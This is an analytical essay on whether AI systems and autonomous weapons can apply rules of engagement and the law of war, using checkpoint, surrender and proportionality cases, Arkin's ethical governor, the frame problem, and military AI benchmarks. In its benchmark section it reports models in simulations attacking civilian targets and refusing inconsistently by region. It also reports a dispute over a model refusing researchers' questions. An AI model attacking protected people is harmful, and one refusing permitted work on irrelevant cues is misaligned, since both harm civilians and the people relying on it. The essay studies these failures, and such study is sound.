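Rules of engagement are a military's directives on when and how its troops may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, explains that the US secretary of defense approves standing rules for operations abroad, and that commanders add further rules for each mission. The standing rules date from 2005 and are partly secret, but the guide reprints the unclassified parts. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists rules from which any country can assemble its own set. Rule 23A prohibits warning shots, for example, while 23D permits them. Many rules contain the word "SPECIFY" where a commander must fill in a place, a distance or a group of people.

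Rules of engagement must be at least as strict as the law of war. Within that limit, much of their content is policy. In a sample exchange from Cole and colleagues, a naval commander asks to enter a country's territorial waters to disrupt smuggling, and his superior refuses because the UN secretary-general is about to take diplomatic action. That is a sensible reason, but a machine that obeyed the resulting rule perfectly wouldn't have learned any ethics from it. Politicians can also promise looser rules without changing which killings are wrong. In March 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said there would be "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran, according to Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026).

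Rules of engagement also differ in how they treat actions they don't mention. The American standing rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic that nobody has restricted. Cole and colleagues take the opposite approach, in which a commander must assume that, except in self-defence, she has no authority to do anything the rules don't mention. A machine given a complete list of either kind would still need to be programmed with the right default for actions not on the list.

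### A car that does not slow down

Much of the guidance on when to shoot depends on a few terms. In the American rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, meant to obstruct the forces' mission. Soldiers may respond to either in self-defence. The authorities can also declare an entire force hostile. Soldiers may then attack its members before they do anything threatening, unless those members are surrendering or too sick or wounded to fight.

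Positive identification requires forces to establish what a target is before attacking it. A card that American troops carried in Iraq in 2003 defined it as "reasonable certainty" that the target was a legitimate military one. Cole and colleagues let a commander be more exact by requiring her forces to identify targets by sight, or by a set number of methods from a list that includes thermal imaging and flight paths. Software can count how many methods agree, but deciding how many must agree before certainty is reasonable is harder.

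Suppose a corporal is guarding a checkpoint on the road into the town. A grey car passes the "slow down" sign 200 metres away at 60 km/h, so it will reach her in 12 seconds. Under her rules of engagement card, which follows one of the Sanremo models, she may use deadly force in response to a hostile act or hostile intent against her or her unit. She must give a warning first if there is time, and use no more force than she needs to stop the threat.

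| What the corporal has to settle | How she can settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the car pass the sign without slowing? | By looking |
| Has she given a warning? | By remembering what she did |
| Did the driver notice and understand it? | By interpreting how the car moved afterwards |
| Is there time for another warning? | By measuring speed and distance, then judging how much time is enough |
| Does the driver intend to attack? | By interpreting everything she knows about the car, the road and the past few weeks |
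| Is the attack imminent? | By interpreting the same facts |
| Would less force stop the car? | By predicting what the driver and the engine will do |
| Has the car stopped? | By looking |

A soldier shouts through a loudspeaker at the driver of an approaching car and shines a laser at the windscreen. She fires a warning shot when the car is 80 metres away. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* recommends measures like these partly because a driver's response is evidence of what he intends. A driver who ignores all three is more likely to be a suicide bomber than one who brakes. But his brakes may have failed, or he may have accelerated because he thought bandits were shooting at him.

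Cole and colleagues list failure to respond to such measures as one possible indicator of hostile intent, but warn that there is "no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine" it. The American rules tell forces to decide whether an attack is imminent by assessing all the facts known at the time, and add that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". That definition can cover many situations. The Yeshiva World's *COUNTDOWN TO CONFLICT*, relaying a Fox News report, quotes an American official who said that commanders in the Gulf could act if they saw Iranian missile launchers moving, without waiting for Iran to fire first. A launcher may be moving because its crew is about to fire or because they are hiding it, just as the driver may be speeding for several reasons.

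A soldier from another country might not be allowed to shoot at the same car. Gaston (2017) explains that most European countries base soldiers' right of self-defence on domestic law and interpret that right narrowly, which makes it harder for their soldiers to respond to ambiguous threats. In Afghanistan, policy or tactical restrictions often also prevented them from using rules of engagement based on hostile acts and intent. A British soldier told Gaston that a narrow rule meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". A broader rule puts more of the risk on drivers. We can't tell how to divide the risk just by defining hostile intent more carefully.

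Soldiers are supposed to ask when the rules are unclear and there is time. Commanders who find a rule unclear must seek clarification, and the 2003 card told troops who couldn't identify a target to contact the next commander up. The corporal has less than five seconds after the warning shot, so she can't ask anyone or consult her card. The American guide says that a soldier in a crisis has to rely on principles she absorbed in training.

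That training consists largely of examples. The guide describes an exercise in which a squad runs a roadblock while role players approach peacefully, grow agitated and may eventually start shooting. Soldiers learn to recognise hostile intent this way without being given a complete definition. This is good evidence that armies haven't codified hostile intent, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn to recognise it, since engineers also train neural networks on examples.

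An engineer could avoid the problem by giving a machine a simpler rule, such as to fire at any car that comes within 50 metres after three warnings. The machine could apply this rule perfectly, but it would kill every driver whose brakes failed. It might still kill fewer innocent people than frightened soldiers do. But the engineer would have replaced a judgment about the driver's intentions with a measurement of the car's position.

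The simpler rule would also lose part of its justification. The corporal is allowed to shoot on uncertain evidence because she and her unit could die if she waits. If a machine guards the checkpoint alone, no soldier there would die if it waited, so it could let the car come much closer and look for children in the back seat. An army might still want to protect an expensive machine or the people further down the road, but it would have to justify the shooting on those grounds rather than just copy the rule from the corporal's card.

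### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to build such rules into a weapon is the design by Arkin that Howard wanted to build on, an "ethical governor" from the late 2000s. The governor is a program that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. Its designers give it two kinds of constraint. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of war, such as a ban on attacking a cemetery or a mosque. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and the mission, such as an order to attack enemy forces in a particular valley. It then works through four steps:

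1. It receives the proposed attack, together with the robot's information about the target and its surroundings.
2. It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies.
3. It also blocks the attack unless at least one obligation calls for it.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would reduce it. If the harm would be too great for a target of that importance whatever it chose, it blocks the attack.

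The robot therefore holds its fire by default. It may attack only if something requires the attack and nothing forbids it. This is closer to the Sanremo approach than to the American one. In a simulation based on an incident in Afghanistan, the governor blocked a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

Armies already give people similar procedures. Cole and colleagues provide an eleven-step targeting checklist, in which most steps lead either to an instruction not to attack or to the next step. Some steps would be easy to automate. The attacker first checks whether she has authority under her orders and whether the target is on a no-strike list, and software could look up both answers. She then considers whether the target makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and whether destroying it now would offer a definite military advantage. The gun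 that was shelling the town clearly met both conditions while it was firing. It is less clear that it still meets them now that it is wrecked, because the enemy may or may not be able to repair it.

The governor and the checklist show that we can codify much of what happens after someone has described the situation. But in the case of the truck at the gun position, the description was the hard part. Arkin could reply that describing things is a problem for sensors and recognition software, not for ethics. That may be fair for deciding whether a building is a mosque, but it is less convincing for deciding whether a target offers a definite advantage, because that is most of what the commander has to decide.

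The last step of the checklist permits the attack but requires the attacker to keep monitoring, because she has a duty to reassess if circumstances change. The captain's munition, searching the wood forty minutes after launch, would have to monitor and reassess for her.

### Heller's "machine logic"

Heller thinks critics exaggerate how much interpretation the law of war requires. He says the law is based on pairs of categories, such as combatant and civilian, or fighting and surrendering, and that soldiers can generally tell which category applies from what they see. A man in enemy uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A tank is a lawful target even if it is carrying wounded men, provided the attack is proportionate. A soldier who wants to surrender doesn't count as surrendering until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine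 logic" and thinks soldiers couldn't obey the law without it, because people are terrible at identifying one another's mental states.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that this conception of the law is narrow and favours machines from the start. They also hold that the law developed around human agents. But computers can follow rules that presumably developed around humans, such as those of chess. To refute Heller, Schwarz and Renic would have to show that particular rules require an understanding that machines lack.

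The corporal's card contains such a rule, or at least one that can't be applied using visible categories alone. She can see how the car is moving, but she has to decide what the driver intends. Heller allows that some cases require human judgment, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns. His claim therefore fits a battle between uniformed armies much better than a checkpoint where nearly everyone is a civilian. He could add that if the corporal is bad at judging drivers' intentions, a machine might make fewer mistakes. That would be an excellent reason to consider using the machine, but the driver's intention still wouldn't be a visible category.

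Even where Heller is right about the law, he may have shown little about ethics. The legal categories are easy to apply partly because they ignore facts that can matter morally. The law generally allows soldiers to kill a conscript who is waiting for a chance to desert, and doesn't require them to check. There are good reasons for this, since soldiers who had to investigate every enemy's plans would soon be killed. But rules that a machine can apply don't necessarily codify ethics, just as marking essays by word count wouldn't codify good writing.

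### Why "excessive" has no scale

The hardest step in the checklist is proportionality, which requires judging whether the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive". Suppose trucks carry shells to the gun across a bridge, and an attack on the bridge will probably kill five civilians. Two officers agree about every fact, but one thinks destroying the bridge would justify as many as ten civilian deaths and the other thinks only three. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and they can't look up the answer.

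A scale would need a common unit for civilian lives and military advantages, and nobody has found one that states accept. We can count the dead, but the value of a military advantage depends on the rest of the campaign. The bridge may be vital if an offensive begins tomorrow and nearly worthless if both sides are about to sign a ceasefire. A published scale would also be dangerous, because if a state announced that a bridge was worth five civilians, its enemy could shield the bridge by keeping six there.

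Some answers are still better than others. Nobody thinks a commander may kill a hundred civilians to destroy one truck, or that a few broken windows would make it wrong to destroy the enemy's headquarters. A machine could learn to recognise such extreme cases. In the cases between them, it would have to give an answer that many reasonable officers would reject.

According to Cole and colleagues, commanders may prohibit attacks that they expect to kill more than a specified number of people, or people of a specified kind, such as children. A machine could apply a limit of two deaths, for example, if it could estimate the casualties. But an attack within the limit must still satisfy the rule of proportionality. Killing two civilians to destroy a single radio would probably be excessive.

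Arkin's governor also requires someone to specify beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable for targets of each level of importance. The program then only applies that person's judgment. This is a reasonable way to use software, and it fits the view that moral judgment belongs to the deployer. But whoever set the figure for bridges hadn't seen the particular bridge being attacked, and didn't know what would be crossing it or what else would be happening in the war that day.

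The word "proportionality" has another meaning in self-defence, where it forbids using more force than is needed to stop the threat. The corporal must therefore consider whether a shot at the engine would stop the car. A machine that could apply each rule correctly might still apply the wrong one if it failed to distinguish the two meanings.

### Testing AI systems on the law of war

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested how well language models comply with the law of war across 136 military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0%. Qwen3.5, a large open-source model, scored 79.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on modest hardware, scored 31.0%. This gap matters for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link may have to rely on a small model.

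Models that more often identified which legal constraints applied also tended to comply better. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if noticing that a rule applies is a large part of obeying it. The strongest models avoided egregious errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when they had to balance several tactical objectives. The models may have been wrong in these cases, but scoring their answers required deciding what was excessive, and officers might disagree with some of those decisions.

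A model's refusals were also a poor indicator of how well it followed the law. Claude refused only 8.1% of the requests. No model refused any scenario set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although those scenarios were just as violent as the others. A weapon that fired in one region but not in another, given the same facts, would be following some pattern other than the law of war.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 conflict simulations across three regions, with three older models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, making a series of decisions as agents. Drinkall measured how often the models attacked civilian and dual-use targets and how many civilian casualties they tolerated. All three attacked civilian objects, in breach of the rule of distinction, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. This is worrying because distinction is meant to be the easy rule, the one that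 best fits Heller's visible categories. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) is another benchmark for the safety of language models in military settings. Newer models may do better, and neither test measured how a real weapon would behave when smoke obscured its camera, but a model can know a rule and still break it several decisions into a crisis.

The *ASIMOV* programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of situations in which armies might use autonomous systems, and for how ready those systems are to handle them. DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values down systematically and find ways to evaluate and quantify them. DARPA (2024) then awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a two-phase programme lasting 24 months and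 compares the planned measure with the levels engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

These are plans rather than findings, but the idea is promising. If armies could reliably tell easy cases from hard ones, they could restrict autonomous weapons to the easy ones, and nobody would have to codify the rest. But an easy case can become hard without warning. A munition may be sent to find men with mortars in an empty wood, which is about as easy as such cases get, and then find one of them walking away in tears. To recognise that the case had changed, it would need some of the judgment the restriction was meant to make unnecessary.

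### Permission to attack

Suppose the sergeant in the wood comes across an enemy soldier washing his socks in a stream. The soldier belongs to a declared hostile force, is unhurt and isn't surrendering. He is therefore among those who "may be attacked" under the model card for armed conflict, but the card gives no guidance on whether the sergeant should attack him. The sergeant might shoot him, take him prisoner, or leave him alone because a shot would give away the patrol's position or because killing him would achieve nothing.

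A soldier who has permission to fire can still decide whether to do so, but a machine's designers have to settle what it will do whenever it has permission. They could have it attack every time, which would turn "may" into "must". They could add more rules about when to hold back, but these would soon need words such as "pointless" and "unnecessary", which are no easier to define than "excessive". Or they could train it to make the choice, but then rules would no longer determine that choice. With Arkin's governor, the problem falls to whoever writes the obligations. If an order to attack all enemy forces in the wood covers the man at the stream, nothing in the four steps gives the robot a reason to spare him.

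The American standing rules describe rules of engagement as a tool that "can never substitute for" a commander's "sound judgment". Armies write these rules for people who have had months of training and who already knew a good deal about right and wrong when they enlisted. The rules cover many of the clearest prohibitions, such as those on attacking a listed hospital or a man with his hands up. They give much less guidance on how to judge a stranger's intentions or weigh civilian lives against the value of destroying a bridge, and hardly any on when to spare someone whom it would be lawful to kill. The written rules might be nearly enough in a battle between warships far from any civilians, but the corporal at the checkpoint has to rely on judgment while the car is still 80 metres away.

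## Whether a machine can understand a combat situation

The corporal at the checkpoint has to pick out which facts about the grey car matter. Its speed does, and the driver's age or the bandits on the road behind him might. Its colour matters only if someone warned her that morning about a grey car. She does this without noticing, but for decades nobody knew how to make a computer do it. AI researchers and philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem.

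### Painting and moving a gun

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original, narrower version of the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to work out the results of actions by logic. Suppose a program keeps track of a field gun using two rules. Painting the gun gives it the new colour, and moving it puts it in the new place. The gun starts out green and in the valley. Its crew paint it white and drag it up the hill. The gun is now white and on the hill, but the program can prove only that it is on the hill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains, with a similar example, that neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a thing changes its colour.

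The designers can add rules such as "moving the gun does not change its colour" and "painting the gun does not change its position". These rules are called frame axioms. The program needs one for almost every pair of an action and a property, so with 50 actions and 400 properties it would need nearly 20,000.

A simpler approach is to have the program assume that nothing has changed unless there is evidence that it has. Classical logic can't express this assumption, because the program must drop it when it finds an exception, and in classical logic adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion, but these had problems too. In the Yale shooting problem, which Hanks and McDermott published in 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a man. The program should conclude that the man is dead. But if it only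 looks for the story with the fewest unexplained changes, it can equally well conclude that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Later methods avoid this result, and the narrow problem is now more or less solved.

### What the explosion changed

Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor extended the name "frame problem" to a wider problem. In 1978 Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true as it acts, and in 1983 Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-examine. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the objections that philosophers group under this name "merely superficially related", but the wider problem is the one that matters for weapons.

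Suppose an armed robot reaches a farmhouse where a mortar crew is hiding. It blows in the front door, orders the men through a loudspeaker to come out with their hands up, and waits thirty seconds, but nobody comes. Its designers have programmed it to treat men who ignore an order to surrender as still fighting. But the explosion has deafened these men. The robot has updated its record of the door, and perhaps of the dust in the hall, but not of the men's hearing, because few people would list that among the effects of opening a door. A soldier whose own ears were ringing would probably think that the men might not have heard the order.

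The designers could add hearing to the list, but the explosion might also have blocked the stairs, or woken a child whom one of the men is now holding, so that he can't raise his hands. Many programs update only the facts their task involves, which McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot using this strategy that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the cup's position but not that of a spoon resting in it. Assuming that most things stay the same is also riskier in war than in a kitchen, because detonating a bomb changes far more of a room than painting an object in it does.

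A faster computer wouldn't be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone first has to see that the two are relevant. The robot could likewise look up whether explosions deafen people, but only if something prompted it to connect that question with the silence in the farmhouse. Fodor thought anything might be relevant, and compared the robot's difficulty to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

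McDermott replied that people overlook things too. A tired soldier might not think of the men's ears either, so we shouldn't demand that a machine never miss anything. Fodor answered that this doesn't settle what a machine should consider and what it should ignore.

### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus thought that rules about relevance would need further rules without end. The robot must recognise a possible surrender before it can tell that hearing matters. To do so, it must pick out the relevant features of the scene, but which features are relevant depends on a wider situation that it must also recognise. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

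Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they understand a situation through skills they have learned with their bodies, not by assembling facts. An experienced driver slows down for a wet bend without thinking about friction, and she couldn't state everything she knows about wet bends. Similarly, a soldier who has carried mortar shells may be able to see from the way a man walks whether his pack is full, and one who has been too frightened to move may recognise a man who stays where he is because he is terrified. If Dreyfus is right, nobody can put all of this knowledge into statements, so a program that consists of statements will lack some of it.

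It is less clear that a machine needs a body to acquire such knowledge. A male obstetrician learns to recognise the stages of a labour he will never go through, and a neural network might learn from video how people walk under a load. Dreyfus could reply, correctly, that the obstetrician has at least felt pain. We would then need to find out how much bodily experience a given judgment requires, which may differ between judgments about walking and judgments about pain.

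Dreyfus was also unimpressed by early robots that responded directly to their surroundings instead of storing facts about them. He said they "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem. A landmine also avoids the problem, because it responds only to pressure and never has to determine what is relevant.

### When recognition is not enough

Bo argues that recognising objects isn't enough, and gives the example of a machine that mistakes a pickup for a tank. Heller replies that telling them apart is the same task for a person as for a machine, since both have to know what trucks and tanks look like. He is right about pickups, but people are harder to classify. Bo says many states recognise that it is still difficult to train a system to identify the wounded, people who are surrendering, and civilians who have stopped taking part in the fighting.

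Heller accepts that a case of two boys playing with toy guns requires human judgment. Suppose the boys crouch behind a wall, point their guns at a patrol and shout. A better camera might solve this case by distinguishing plastic from steel. But if one of the boys is playing with a real rifle he found, the camera would correctly detect a rifle, and it would still be wrong to shoot him. Recognizing that he is playing requires knowing how children play, and seeing the signs of it when the boys giggle, take turns pretending to die, and look round to see if the soldiers are watching.

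Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a case from Afghanistan much like Zárdai's, in which his team recognised what they were seeing. They concluded that a girl of five or six with some goats was scouting for the Taliban. Scharre says the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. They knew that a child so young couldn't understand what she was taking part in. A machine with a rule against shooting small children would have spared her too. But the rule needs an age limit, while the reason for it weakens gradually as children grow up. It is also unclear what the rule should require if the child is carrying a bomb towards a crowded bus.

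Surrender looks easier to recognise, and Heller thinks it is a matter of classification. The First Additional Protocol protects anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape, but it doesn't list the signs that count as surrender. A man with a broken arm can't raise both hands, and at night he might push his rifle out of the trench butt first. To understand him, a soldier has to know why someone would give up the weapon that protects him.

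A feigned surrender may look exactly like a real one. A soldier who sees a man with his arms raised has to consider why he is walking towards her instead of waiting where he is, what his friends in the trench are doing, and whether they faked a surrender an hour ago. She may still be wrong. A machine could avoid some of this difficulty by holding its fire until the man reached for a weapon, because if it were deceived, no soldier would die unless some were following close behind it. But a munition circling overhead can't take prisoners. If the man lowers his arms after ten minutes and walks off, it would have to work out whether he is escaping or has given up waiting for someone to collect him.

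The Protocol also protects a fighter whose wounds have left him unable to defend himself. Suppose a fighter is lying on his back with a stomach wound and a pistol in his hand. A machine may detect the wound and the pistol correctly, but it also has to determine whether he can still lift the pistol, and whether he is gripping it to use it or because he is in pain. Dreyfus's claim about bodily experience is most plausible here. Even so, doctors learn a lot about wounds by studying other people's injuries, and a machine trained on medical records might estimate the man's strength better than a frightened private would. The machine would also need to connect its estimate with the reason for sparing him, which is that he can no longer hurt anyone. A man just as weak could still be very dangerous if he were holding a detonator.

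### What general models know

Earlier programs had almost none of this knowledge. The best-known attempt to supply it was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 in which people wrote common sense down as formal statements. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls its results "rather unimpressive", given the huge resources that went into it.

Today's general models learn much everyday knowledge from text and images without anyone having to write it out as rules. If we ask one why men in a farmhouse might not answer a loudspeaker just after an explosion, it can suggest that they can't hear. Dreyfus and Fodor were mainly attacking programs that reason from stored sentences, so critics can no longer rely on their arguments alone to show that machines lack common sense. Some philosophers, however, think the frame problem arises for neural networks too.

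But we helped the model by indicating in our question that the silence needed explaining. The robot at the farmhouse would have to notice this on its own, among everything else its sensors detected. Without a radio link, it might also have to rely on a small model like the one that did badly in WARBENCH.

Heller fairly points out that armies can't train soldiers for every situation either. But when her training doesn't cover a situation, a soldier can still draw on twenty years of ordinary life. A general model has been trained on an enormous amount of other people's writing about ordinary life, which may be nearly as useful in some cases and useless in others.

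A high average score wouldn't show whether a system can handle unusual cases, since most scenes in a test may be ordinary. We would learn more from pairs of scenes that look alike but differ in what matters, such as a wounded man reaching for his rifle and one reaching for a bandage. Pairs that look different but are morally the same would also help, such as two men surrendering, one with his hands up and the other pushing out his rifle butt first. A system that had only learned the usual signs would probably get many of these pairs wrong. One that handled unfamiliar pairs well would have passed a much harder test, whether or not we would say it understood them.

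### What error rates measure

Even simple equipment has no single error rate. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps it clean. Glare from snow can blind an optical sensor, and thick leaves can hide a person's heat. So we should ask how reliable a weapon is for a particular task, place and crew.

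In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified tanks about 84% of the time, while Maven, the American military's system for finding targets in images, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but tanks are much easier to identify than people who have stopped fighting.

A system can also do what its designers intended and still hit the wrong target. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source they detect, and most can't tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* blames the people who use such a missile in areas with civilian transmitters, since its behaviour is entirely predictable. That seems right, but the enemy can also predict the missile's behaviour and may put a strong transmitter beside a clinic.

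Scharre describes an older test in which engineers spent several days training a detection system on marines walking around, then challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree. A current model might well detect people moving under a box, but the marines succeeded by doing things that weren't in the training data, as a real enemy would try to do.

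The most widely quoted figure from recent wars concerns Israel's Lavender system. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed officers, that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of them. This is a claim about an internal check, not an independent measurement. The Israeli military denied that Lavender was a list of people to attack and described it as a database for comparing intelligence. If the figure is accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people Lavender identified had no link to Hamas. The figure does not show how many of the other 900 were lawful targets, or who was at home with those who were bombed.

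SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the military systems used in the American war with Iran included Anthropic's model Claude. That does not show how many targets Claude helped to choose, or how many of those targets were wrong.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, fell out in early 2026 over whether AI models could run weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop. He didn't oppose these weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. But he added that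 without proper oversight they couldn't be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" that professional troops show every day. He gave no figures for either claim. The claim about judgment is closer to one about understanding than the claim about reliability, which concerns mistakes in general.

Earlier that day the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon didn't want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to the Associated Press' *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026). He added that it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and wouldn't let any company dictate its operational decisions. In a January memo, the Department of War (2026) had told its staff to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect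 alignment".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the department already had many regulations on autonomy (Breaking Defense, 2026). He later defended autonomy with two examples, a Chinese hypersonic missile that the United States has 90 seconds to stop and a laser that shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. According to SecurityWeek, he said that Anthropic offered an exception for each case he raised, but that he couldn't predict everything the military might need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputed parts of his account.

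Michael's examples suit his purpose, but they don't address Amodei's worry about judgment, because a weapon aimed at a missile doesn't have to recognize a surrender or a child at play. His complaint about exceptions is stronger, because a company can't list every acceptable use in advance any more than an army can list every case in which a soldier should hold her fire. But allowing "any lawful use" still leaves the question of reliability. It is unlawful to use a weapon that can't distinguish civilians from fighters in a place full of both, so somebody has to decide whether the model can. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the company should have a say in that decision.

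The department's rules on human judgment leave room for argument. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the January memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment. The memo doesn't mention that requirement, though it does order officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with its own directives. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that appropriate human judgment has never been clearly defined. The proposed Senate rules would require human supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected its targets. In June a presidential memorandum started the process of updating the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate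 Deployment of AI* (2026).

The department barred Anthropic's products from its supply chain in March, and the company sued. A district court ruled against the department in August under one statute. In September an appeals court upheld the exclusion under a different statute, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

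By then the argument about reliability had shifted from Amodei's fear that a model would attack the wrong people to the department's fear that it would refuse to work. Steptoe says the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and on the department's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. That concern is reasonable, but a sergeant who refuses to shoot the weeping deserter is unreliable in the department's sense and shows the judgment Amodei was talking about. Before relying on a model, a commander would want to know whether it refuses because the men in the truck are wounded or because of some irrelevant word in her instructions.

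### At sea, in trenches and in cities

Whether a weapon needs that sort of judgment depends on where an army uses it. Heller expects machines to do well in the air and at sea long before they do well in dense cities. Few other things look like a destroyer, and there may be no civilians within a hundred kilometres of it. A weapon that only has to tell destroyers from tankers can do so without understanding why sailors' lives matter. But once the destroyer is sinking and its crew are in the water, the law protects them as shipwrecked. A weapon that attacks the lifeboats because they came from a warship has classified them correctly but failed to recognise that the people in them are now protected.

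*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* suggests that an army might also send autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench, if it confined them to that trench and a short period. Nobody makes further judgments about the men in a trench while shells are falling on it, so it is hard to see why drones should need to. This is a good argument if the drones, like shells, cannot see. But if a drone's camera shows a man holding up his empty hands, the army cannot say it had no way of knowing he was surrendering. The better the drones can see, the more they resemble soldiers entering the trench, who would have to spare him.

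In a city, most of the people the weapon detects may be civilians, and the fighters may dress like them. It has to infer who is fighting from what people do, and the same act can have several explanations. A man on a roof with a phone may be directing mortar fire or trying to get a signal to call his mother. A classifier might learn that men on roofs with phones are usually spotters in this war, and be right about most of them. To spare a man who is calling his mother, it would have to take into account that the mortars stopped an hour ago, that the networks are down in the streets below, and that he is crying.

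## What tests of moral reasoning in current AI systems show

If someone described the man on the roof to a current general model, it could easily suggest that he was calling his mother. The machines that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had in mind in 2015 couldn't have discussed him at all. Lazar, a philosopher whose lab tests language models on moral cases, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that until about mid-2022 it was fanciful to expect any AI system to understand reasons for action. He now thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person.

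It is therefore clear that machines can produce sensible moral arguments. But a model is trained on many arguments written by people, and it might reproduce them without judging anything. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Julia Haas and colleagues call the difficulty of telling reproduction from judgment the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a coauthor, told UAB Reporter (2026) that he doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though future ones might.

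If a model judges a case on its merits, its verdict should stay the same when only irrelevant wording changes, and should change when a morally important fact does. The reasons it gives should also be the ones that determine its answer. Many studies instead test whether people agree with the answer or like it, which is easier.

### Answers that people approve of

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early attempt to teach a machine ethics from people's moral judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the final published version of the research. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives some of Delphi's answers. Delphi rated ignoring a phone call from one's boss as bad, even on a workday, but justifiable during a meeting.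 It did worse with unlawful acts, and could label running a red light acceptable if the driver was in a hurry.

Users soon found stranger answers. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Some limit is defensible, but few people would set it between those amounts. Delphi's answers could match people's judgments in ordinary cases and still be very odd in unusual ones.

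In a later study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4 had written half and university students the other half, and the raters preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to style.

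*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) set GPT-4o a harder test, comparing its advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in nuance.

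These results are impressive, but they concern how readers rate advice, and a person who encounters an autonomous weapon receives no advice to rate. Also, a reader who prefers the more fluent of two answers hasn't checked whether either would still hold if the facts changed.

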